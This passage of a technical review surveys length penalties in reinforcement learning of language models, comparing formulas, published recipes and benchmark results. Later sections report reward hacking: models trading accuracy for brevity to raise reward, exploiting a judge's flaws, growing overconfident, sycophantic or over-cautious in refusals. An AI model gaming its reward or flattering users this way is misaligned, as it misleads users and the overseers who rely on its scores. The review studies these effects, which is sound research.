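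Li and colleagues conclude that length control is weak while rewards are low and strengthens as they rise. This holds within a group, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of the effect between groups. Four answers with rewards of 0.10 to 0.12 produce the same advantages as four answers of the same lengths with rewards five times larger, 0.50 to 0.60, because the division cancels the factor of five. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question the same low positive score, length determines which ones training favours, just as it would under an additive penalty.

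### Rewards must not be negative

A multiplier below 1 moves a reward towards zero. This raises a negative reward, and raises it more for longer answers. If wrong answers in the example scored −1 instead of 0, the 200-token answer would end up at −0.97 and the 3,800-token answer at −0.61. Training would then favour long wrong answers over short ones.

Negative rewards are common. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), for example, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for one without a final answer in the required format. To use a multiplier with such a scheme, a developer first has to convert the rewards to a scale that starts at zero. Reward models can also return negative numbers, so Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through the logistic function to get a value between 0 and 1.

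With a multiplier, the ranking of answers also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Suppose a short answer has a reward of 0.6 and a multiplier of 0.9, and a longer one has a reward of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.75. The longer answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.54. Adding 1 to both rewards wouldn't affect ordinary GRPO, which only uses differences from the mean, but with the multiplier the short answer would now score higher, 1.44 to 1.35. A reward of zero should therefore mean that an answer is worth nothing.

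Some developers deliberately penalise short wrong answers more than long ones. One set-up in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives very short wrong answers a reward of −10, rising to 0 near the length limit, while the reward for correct answers falls from 2 to 1 as they get longer. This schedule rewards a model for continuing to work on a question it is getting wrong, but it would also reward filler in wrong answers.

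### Penalties in published training recipes

The penalties that developers describe in their own reports are mostly additive, but they usually limit where the charge applies.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, charges only for answers close to the length limit:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

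A gradual length penalty takes half a point from an answer of 18,432 tokens. It was meant to fix a problem with cutting answers off at the token limit. Marking every cut-off answer as a failure penalizes sound reasoning that ran long, whereas a gradual penalty starts lowering the score before an answer reaches the limit.

The researchers added their techniques one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions, ignoring cut-off answers raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. The gradual penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. The order may have affected these gains, so they show only roughly how much each technique helps.

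This charge also applies to wrong answers, but it gives the model no reason to answer in 200 tokens instead of 10,000. With rewards of 1 and −1, a correct answer that reaches the limit still scores 0, above any wrong answer. The threshold matters because a low one can penalize necessary tokens. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a similar formula that starts charging at 4,096 tokens, a length many hard questions need. *DARTS* (2026), which kept earlier settings for its length penalty, found that a larger penalty lowered performance on other tasks by 2% to 7%.

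*DAPO* also discards any question that the model gets right every time or wrong every time. If the filter uses correctness, this removes the groups in which length would be the only signal. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines what can happen when the filter uses the length-adjusted score instead. Wrong answers of different lengths then have different scores, so the group appears informative and may stay in the training data. Anyone who adds a length penalty to this kind of code should check which score the filter uses.

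Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and charge for missing it:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - \alpha\,\lvert \text{target} - \ell \rvert$$

"Correct" is 1 or 0, and α is 0.0003, so being 1,000 tokens off costs 0.3. The penalty is additive, but a very short answer pays for missing the target too, which removes most of the incentive to give up early. The aim is to let users set the length, and an easy question gets as many tokens as a hard one. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling and uses a multiplier:

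$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} \times \text{clip}\left(\alpha\,(\text{target} - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps the factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the target earns 0.5, and shorter ones earn more.

The exact version, trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, came within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Its accuracy was about one point lower than that of the same model trained without length targets. L1-Max eliminated that difference and sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact version. But L1-Max also trained for 120 more steps, so the multiplier may not account for all of the improvement.

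At least two other developers adopted these penalties. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained across many separate computers, describes using the exact penalty with a few fixed target lengths, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the Korean company Naver, describes about 300 training steps with the exact penalty to teach length control, followed by about 100 with L1-Max to shorten the reasoning where possible. The token budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384.

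Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a penalty based on where an answer falls between the shortest and longest in its group:

$$b = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives *b*, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives *b* only if *b* is negative, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. The table applies these penalties to the four answers, using a 2,000-token target and the same α for both versions of L1, and a weight of 1 for Kimi k1.5.

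| Answer | L1 (exact) | L1-Max | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,800 tokens | −0.54 | 0 | −0.50 |

All three rank the correct answers first. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the Kimi k1.5 formula still penalises the longer ones, which gives the shorter ones a positive advantage. When Li and colleagues tried this penalty, training collapsed, which they attribute to penalising wrong answers for length. Moonshot evidently got it to work in its set-up.

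Moonshot used a simpler rule for agent tasks in its 2026 model, Kimi K3. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski et al., 2026) reports that Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each level of effort, with a reward that drops in a single step when the model exceeds its budget. Moonshot then trained one model to imitate all the experts.

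### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a gated penalty:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} \times \left(1 - \alpha\,\text{logistic}\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question, so an answer that is long because its question is hard is penalized no more than a typical answer to an easy question. The logistic function lies between 0 and 1, and α is below 1, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. With α at 0.2, the correct answers in the example get rewards of 0.95 and 0.85.

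They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for only 100 steps. For the larger model, an α of 0.1 shortened answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one point. On AIME 2024, an α of 0.2 shortened answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Some of the shortening came from the training itself, since answers on both benchmarks also got shorter with α at zero. Compared with that run, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 22% on AIME and by 77% on much easier school maths problems.

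These runs did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, and Arora and Zanette show why that matters. Suppose every answer to a question is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so after the usual GRPO division the shortest answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

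On questions that the model always solves, the push towards short answers doesn't depend on α, so a penalty of 0.01 pushes as hard as a penalty of 0.4. When the division was switched on, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. Gating protects the model on questions it always gets wrong, but not on those it always gets right. A multiplier with a 0-or-1 reward has the same weakness.

A length penalty can also depend on how often the model succeeds. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) multiplies its penalty by the share of correct answers in the group, so the penalty is zero when no answer is correct and applies in full when all are. Wrong answers to easy questions are still penalized for length, which gives a short wrong answer some advantage over a long one.

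### Setting the strength of the multiplier

Li and colleagues choose *a* by asking what should happen to a typical good answer. They imagine one that has the group's highest reward and its average length, and require its advantage not to be negative:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1 + a} \ge \text{mean adjusted reward in the group}$$

In the four-answer example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.38, so the condition holds. They try several values of *a* early in training, count how often the condition holds for each, and keep the largest value that meets it almost every time (99.9%, for example).

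A stricter rule would require every correct answer to have a positive advantage, but this fails more often as the share of correct answers in a group rises. Wrong answers pull the group's average down, and when there are few of them, a long correct answer can score below that average. If every answer is correct and the lengths differ, the longest answer has a negative advantage however small *a* is, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

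The weaker condition fails in that case too. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 0.86 and 0.67, an average of 0.76, while an answer of average length would earn 0.75. The method therefore discards groups in which every answer has the top reward. This also removes the groups in which the standard deviation would cancel the strength of the charge, so the filter may contribute a good deal to the method's stability.

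Their results with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model show how accuracy depends on *a*:

| *a* | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 0.33 (chosen) | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
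| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |

Below 0.33, answers get longer without getting more accurate. The two-point drop on AIME between 0.20 and 0.10 is probably due to chance, which suggests how much these figures vary between training runs.

### Results on mathematics and code

The main comparison again used the small model and took each method's results after 800 steps. The truncation runs limited answers to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training.

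| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4k | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8k | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplier | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

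The multiplier was more accurate than standard training on both benchmarks and used far fewer tokens. Its advantage over truncation is less clear. On AIME, the multiplier scored 11.5 points higher than the 4k limit but used 5,341 more tokens, a gain of about 2.2 points per 1,000 extra tokens. Someone with a higher penalty weight than that would prefer the truncated model. On MATH500, the truncated model scored only two points lower and used 40% fewer tokens.

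Li and colleagues attribute the collapse of Arora and Zanette's gated penalty on MATH500 to its formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the answer lengths. On easy questions, the correct answers become nearly equal in length, so even a few extra tokens incur a large penalty, and the model learns to leave out necessary steps. In one example, it skipped almost all the working on a question about rotating a complex number. Li and colleagues' multiplier divides by the mean length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when the answers become similar in length.

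That may be right, but the comparison was probably unfair to the gated penalty. All the experiments used the standard GRPO advantage, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette warned against. The 0.01 weight cut MATH500 answers almost as much as the 0.2 weight did, as their √3 calculation predicts. The runs were also eight times as long as the originals.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Trained with the multiplier, it scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens under standard training. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the multiplier mainly saved tokens. Answers were about a third shorter, and accuracy was 41.6% instead of 42.4%.

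It is surprising that charging for tokens would improve accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that each reward applies to fewer tokens in a shorter answer, so more of the learning goes to the steps that matter. A simpler possible explanation is that training cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, and a model that writes less reaches that limit less often.

### Results with a reward model

The case for a multiplier is stronger in open-ended chat, where quality isn't simply right or wrong, so a gated penalty needs a threshold for what counts as good enough. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds, and each led to lower rewards than standard training and shorter answers than the original model's.

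The experiment used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on questions from Chatbot Arena users. The table shows Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and its uncorrected scores on Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
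| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| Multiplier | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of the answers. With the multiplier, answers stayed at their original length and scored slightly higher. If the judge on Arena-Hard-Auto favours length, that bias would have helped standard training, so the Arena-Hard-Auto result is more convincing than the length-corrected one. For the smaller model, standard training lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1% to 33.9%, while training with the multiplier raised it to 44.1%. Language models judged all these answers, and nobody checked the ranking against people's preferences.

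The value of *a* was only 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. If a group averages 1,000 tokens and a 500-token answer has a reward of 0.8, a 1,500-token answer needs a reward only about 0.001 higher to beat it. A charge this small probably works because a reward model often scores answers to the same question similarly, and GRPO enlarges small differences. Because the values of *a* differ so much, a developer can't reuse one kind of reward's value for another.

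*a* is calibrated on the reward model's own scores, so an oracle sample is still needed to check whether the charge is too small to cancel the length bias or so large that it discourages useful detail.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Li and colleagues designed the multiplier and ran all of these tests, including the tests of competing methods. A comparison by researchers with no method of their own would be a better guide. Lamb and colleagues, from Apple and Oxford, come fairly close to that. They compared eleven training objectives, some existing and some new, using the same training code throughout.

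Their models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, worked as agents. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent completes everyday requests by writing code over many turns. Each prompt stated a budget of tokens, tool calls or turns, and the agent saw how much was left after each turn. These were the most relevant rewards:

| Reward | Success over budget | Failure over budget |
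|---|---|---|
| Zero over budget | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one over budget (as in Kimi K3) | −1 | −1 |
| Linear penalty (as in *DAPO*) | Falls steadily | Falls steadily |
| S-shaped penalty | Falls along a curve | Falls along a curve |
| Exponential decay | Shrinks towards 0 | 0 |

Agents trained with a penalty for exceeding their token budget succeeded within budget much more often than agents trained on task success alone. The S-shaped penalty most often gave the highest success rate at a given budget, and the flat penalty of −1 was generally best at keeping agents within budget. A combined step and linear penalty came closest to the best method on average across budgets.

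Exponential decay is the nearest equivalent to a multiplier, since it scales down a success and leaves a failure at zero. It was not the best on any of these three measures, and the methods that were all penalize failures too. This need not contradict the case against additive penalties, because the penalties start only once the agent has exceeded its budget, so an agent that fails well within budget gains nothing by failing sooner. Lamb and colleagues also trained with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small penalty stays small.

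An additive penalty therefore seems safe enough if it applies only to tokens beyond a generous limit. The evidence against additive penalties is strongest when they apply from the first token and GRPO rescales the penalized reward.

### Putting quality strictly before length

The penalties described so far all combine quality and length into one number. An alternative is to let length matter only between equally good answers.

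Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, do this by comparing every pair of answers in a group. When one is correct and the other wrong, the correct one gains α points and the wrong one loses α. When both are correct, the shorter gains one point and the longer loses one. Two wrong answers get nothing. An answer's reward is the sum over all its comparisons. With α at 5, the four answers in the earlier example score:

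| Answer | Against wrong or correct answers | Against the other correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +5 +5 | +1 | 11 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +5 +5 | −1 | 9 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −5 −5 | – | −10 |
| Wrong, 3,800 tokens | −5 −5 | – | −10 |

For quality to come first in every case, α has to be large enough. The worst-placed correct answer in a group of *N* is the longest one when only one other answer is wrong. It gains α once and loses a point to each of the *N* − 2 shorter correct answers. The best that a wrong answer can do is −α, when only one answer is correct. Requiring α − (*N* − 2) > −α gives

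$$\alpha > \frac{N - 2}{2}$$

For groups of eight, α must be above 3, and the experiments used 5. To cover groups that are all correct or all wrong, Yang and colleagues add two imaginary answers to the comparisons, a correct one of maximum length and a wrong one.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average length across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 30%, from 4,137 tokens to 2,879, while accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.8%. One drawback is that only the order of the lengths counts, so a correct answer one token longer than another is penalized as much as one 3,000 tokens longer.

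For open-ended questions, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and that answer gets a bonus if it is also shorter. Reasoning before the answer shrank to almost nothing, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still scored about 10 points higher, in wins minus losses, than one trained without the bonus. But DeepSeek-R1 was the judge in both training and testing, so if the model had learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, its test score would have risen too.

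Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid a combined reward altogether. They first train separate expert models, including one for correct, well-reasoned answers and one for concise answers. A student model then writes its own answers, and each answer goes to the expert for the first requirement it fails:

1. A wrong answer goes to the reasoning expert.
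2. A correct answer with below-average reasoning, as scored by a language-model judge, goes to the same expert.
3. A correct, well-reasoned answer that scores below average for conciseness goes to the conciseness expert.
4. An answer that passes all three checks needs no correction.

The student learns to imitate the chosen expert's word choices on that answer. With more experts, a further step removes any part of a correction that works against a higher-priority expert.

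They tested this on a model with about 30 billion parameters and compared it with several other ways of combining the same goals. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition mathematics questions. The last column is the share of the conciseness expert's improvement that each model achieved.

| Training | Accuracy | Conciseness gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 0% |
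| Sum of rewards, equal weights | 55.9% | 356% |
| Sum of rewards, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0% | 91% |
| Rewards for quality and length only if correct | About 73.4% | 49% |
| Experts in order of priority | 74.5% | 47% |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity were normalised separately and then added with equal weights, a correct answer counted for no more than a short one. Answers shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell by 15 points. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily as brevity prevented most of the loss, but accuracy still ended slightly below its starting point.

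The simple gate in the fourth row did nearly as well as the expert method, with about the same gain in conciseness. The one-point difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, and Jang and colleagues repeated only their own method with different random seeds. The gate needs one training run, while the expert method needs several models before the student can start training.

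## What token penalties can damage and how to check

Most of the training experiments described so far measured token use and accuracy on mathematics. A penalty can look good on both while making the model worse at something nobody measured, such as recalling facts, refusing harmful requests or expressing uncertainty.

### Shorter answers, more confidence, fewer correct facts

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on requests from the public UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. They tried λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps at each value.

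They then tested the trained models on tasks not used in training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. TriviaQA questions have short factual answers, and here the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. In a third test, they asked "Are you sure?" after the model answered, to see whether it abandoned correct answers under pressure. The brackets in the table are 95% intervals.

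| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
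| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

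At λ = 8, answers were a sixth shorter than without the penalty, and MMLU accuracy was unchanged. But TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower, and the model was slightly more confident. Training at λ = 0 left the model close to the original, so the penalty caused the damage, not the training itself. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but too small to be sure of.

The interval for TriviaQA at λ = 8 is very wide. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for a single model is only about ±3 points, so most of the width must come from differences between the four training runs. A developer who trained one model with this penalty might have seen a small drop in score or a severe one.

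### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues see this as bias substitution, in which training exploits confidence instead of length. They explain the rise in confidence by combining two earlier findings. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, sometimes ranking a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Changing "probably about 95 °C, though I'm not certain" to "95 °C" saves tokens and may also raise the reward model's score.

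This reward model has other flaws that training can exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit in which it favoured 10 of 17 features that a stronger judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations.

A token penalty might also increase sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour them. The training experiment showed no clear increase in sycophancy, but the original model was already sycophantic so often that there was little room for an increase.

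The explanation is plausible for the rise in confidence, but dropping hedges doesn't explain why a model would get more trivia questions wrong. Average confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error came from the lost accuracy. The researchers also didn't check whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change.

The experiment also covers only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The penalty was additive and applied from the first token, to chat answers capped at 256 tokens. A multiplier, a gated penalty or a model that reasons at length might behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues cite some support from larger models. In a test by Miao and colleagues (2025) on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a length penalty left a different problem, over-cautious refusals, but this result was based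 on examples rather than a measured comparison. Together these experiments show that substitution can happen, but they don't establish how often.

### Success, substitution, overcorrection or no effect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to true quality and to the unwanted features that the correction didn't target.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
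|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

They place the λ = 8 runs in the bottom right cell, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. Distinguishing substitution from overcorrection helps a developer choose a remedy, because a smaller penalty can often fix overcorrection. But the labels only describe what changed and don't explain why. The same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection if confidence had stayed level.

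A length correction's label can also depend on the data used to design it. One fitted to people's preferences may have different side effects from one fitted to a language model's preferences.

### Why scores on old outputs can't tell these apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer.

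Their proof uses a simple reward equal to length plus confidence plus quality, each on a common scale. The correction removes the length term. Suppose developers use the corrected reward to train four different models. However an evaluator compares the old and new rewards with true quality on the fixed set, the resulting score is the same in all four cases because the set hasn't changed.

The outcome of training is not the same, because it depends on which features go together in each model's own answers. Under the proof's assumptions, if *r* is the correlation between length and another feature in a model's answers, removing the length reward changes the average of that feature by

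$$\Delta = -\frac{r}{\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table sets β to 1. It adapts the paper's example by making longer answers less confident, as in the trivia experiment.

| Model | Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
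| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model C's longer answers are a little better and more hedged than its shorter ones. When training stops favouring length, the model loses some of both the quality and the hedging. Knowing the true quality of the old answers doesn't reveal this loss, because it appears only in answers the model writes after the change.

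A second proof shows that fresh outputs are enough to determine the cell in the table. The evaluator samples answers from the models trained with and without the correction, then measures both quality and the other unwanted features. The result covers only the features on the evaluator's list, so a model could still have picked up a bias that nobody thought to measure.

The first proof shows only that tests on old outputs can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 with their performance in training or selection. There is also an exception when the old answers come from the model about to be trained, because an evaluator can then reweight them to predict what training will do. That prediction is unreliable if the trained model starts writing answers that the original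 almost never wrote.

### No published method had the evidence needed

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. No method had reported results for both quality and the relevant untargeted features on fresh outputs, and none had confidence measurements on fresh outputs. Five methods had evidence of lower quality in some setting. Twelve had reported gains in quality but too few measurements of side effects, and the other thirteen had no isolated measurement of the effect on quality. Some of the methods may have succeeded, but the published results don't show which.

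Two of the five cases come from the researchers' own tests of corrections described earlier. In these tests, each of five reward models picked the best of 64 answers. After the post-hoc calibration by Huang and colleagues, the chosen answers were worse for two reward models and better for two, by less than 2 points of win rate. With AllenAI's reward model, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correction from *One Bias After Another* improved chat answers for four reward models, but the answers AllenAI's model chose with the correction won only 46.2% of comparisons against those it chose without it. The calibration would still have passed the usual check, which is the correlation across prompts described earlier.

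### Accuracy on hard problems

A fixed penalty per token lowers scores most on the questions that need the most reasoning. At 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.95 and a correct answer of 10,000 tokens scores 0.50. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) show the effect on Qwen3-8B in *Implicit Compression Regularization*. They trained it with standard GRPO, with several length penalties and with their own method. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and HMMT is a competition like AIME. Average token counts are in brackets.

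| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 96.1% (1,018) | 66.4% (8,825) | 31.7% (10,688) |
| Penalty relative to the group, as in Kimi k1.5 | 94.8% (513) | 54.6% (6,282) | 24.4% (7,609) |
| Penalty above a fixed length, as in *DAPO* | 95.5% (618) | 60.7% (6,603) | 28.3% (7,630) |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96.1% (713) | 67.5% (7,109) | 34.1% (9,239) |

The Kimi-style penalty halved the length of GSM8K answers and lowered the score by 1.3 points. On AIME 2024, it removed less than a third of the tokens but lowered the score by nearly 12 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 18 points on AIME. A test of mostly easy questions would have hidden nearly all of these losses.

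However, the penalty also saves more tokens on hard questions. Per 1,000 tokens saved, the Kimi-style penalty lowered scores by 4.6 points on AIME 2024, 2.4 on HMMT and 2.6 on the easier GSM8K. Relative to tokens saved, then, the loss was larger on hard questions in AIME but not in HMMT.

Wang and colleagues' own method gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group instead of penalizing length, so the model learns from its own short, correct answers. This saved 19% of the tokens on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. The penalties saved more tokens. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, so other teams might get better results from the penalties.

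They also found a warning sign in the correlation between length and correctness within each group of answers during training. The correlation started negative, meaning that shorter answers were more often correct and there was text that could be cut, and it moved towards zero as the penalties took effect. A positive correlation would mean that correct answers tend to be longer, so more shortening may remove useful reasoning. In the earlier example of four answers, the correct and wrong ones both average 2,000 tokens, so the correlation is zero. The correlation is only a warning sign, because a model may write more when it can't solve a problem, and shortening those answers wouldn't make them correct.

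If the token penalty is too large, a model can increase its reward by giving shorter but less accurate answers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.2-1B earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, its GSM8K answers had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because saving 20 tokens was worth as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy. The paper uses the result to argue that length penalties aren't enough, but a far smaller penalty per token would have been a fairer test.

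Even a length penalty with a small weight can damage training if it applies to wrong answers. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), correct answers earned a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3. Adding a length penalty to wrong answers with a weight of 0.01 made training collapse by step 800, and so did larger weights. This fits the earlier calculation that the weight cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong.

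### When shorter reasoning keeps or raises accuracy

There is also plenty of evidence that token penalties can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. Training with Li and colleagues' multiplier, for instance, led to a higher score on AIME 2024 than standard training, with fewer tokens. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises separate steps instead of whole answers. It estimates a step's importance by how much the step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, then applies most of the penalty to the unimportant steps. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average, and accuracy was 4.3% higher than the original model's.

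The savings can carry over to other subjects. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models only on mathematics, with a penalty that adapts to the question, and found shorter answers with little loss of accuracy in science, coding and other areas. Very large cuts may be harmless on easy questions. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could still solve GSM8K problems with 90% less reasoning, though accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for the model.

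A method that worked in its original tests may fail elsewhere. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced LC-R1, which removes checking that continues after the model has found the right answer, and reported that it shortened reasoning at every level of difficulty. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LC-R1, answers got shorter on every benchmark, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 9.5 points lower than with standard GRPO.

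*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that long answers can themselves cause mistakes. Large models did worse than small ones on about 114 of 1,485 problems. Telling the large models to be brief raised their accuracy on these problems by 26 points. Some of that gain is probably chance, because results on problems picked for poor performance tend to improve on a second attempt. The brief answers also came from a prompt, not from training.

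### Missing steps, caveats and refusals

A prompt can do damage similar to that of a training penalty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to its coding agent in April 2026, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss. After release, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and scores on one of them fell by 3% for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. The lost words evidently mattered to the work, even though the instruction didn't concern the code itself.

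Short answers can also leave out corrections. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that most models spread more misinformation when told to be concise. A likely reason is that rebutting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. Language models judged the answers, so length bias could have produced the result. The researchers reviewed 50 judgements with the conciseness instruction and 50 without it, and found three mistakes in each group. A large bias is therefore unlikely, but the samples are too small to rule out a small one.

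*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with shortened reasoning still refuse harmful requests and recognise questions that the supplied text can't answer. Some of the models were trained to meet length targets with L1, Aggarwal and Welleck's method, while others only had "Be concise" added to their instructions.

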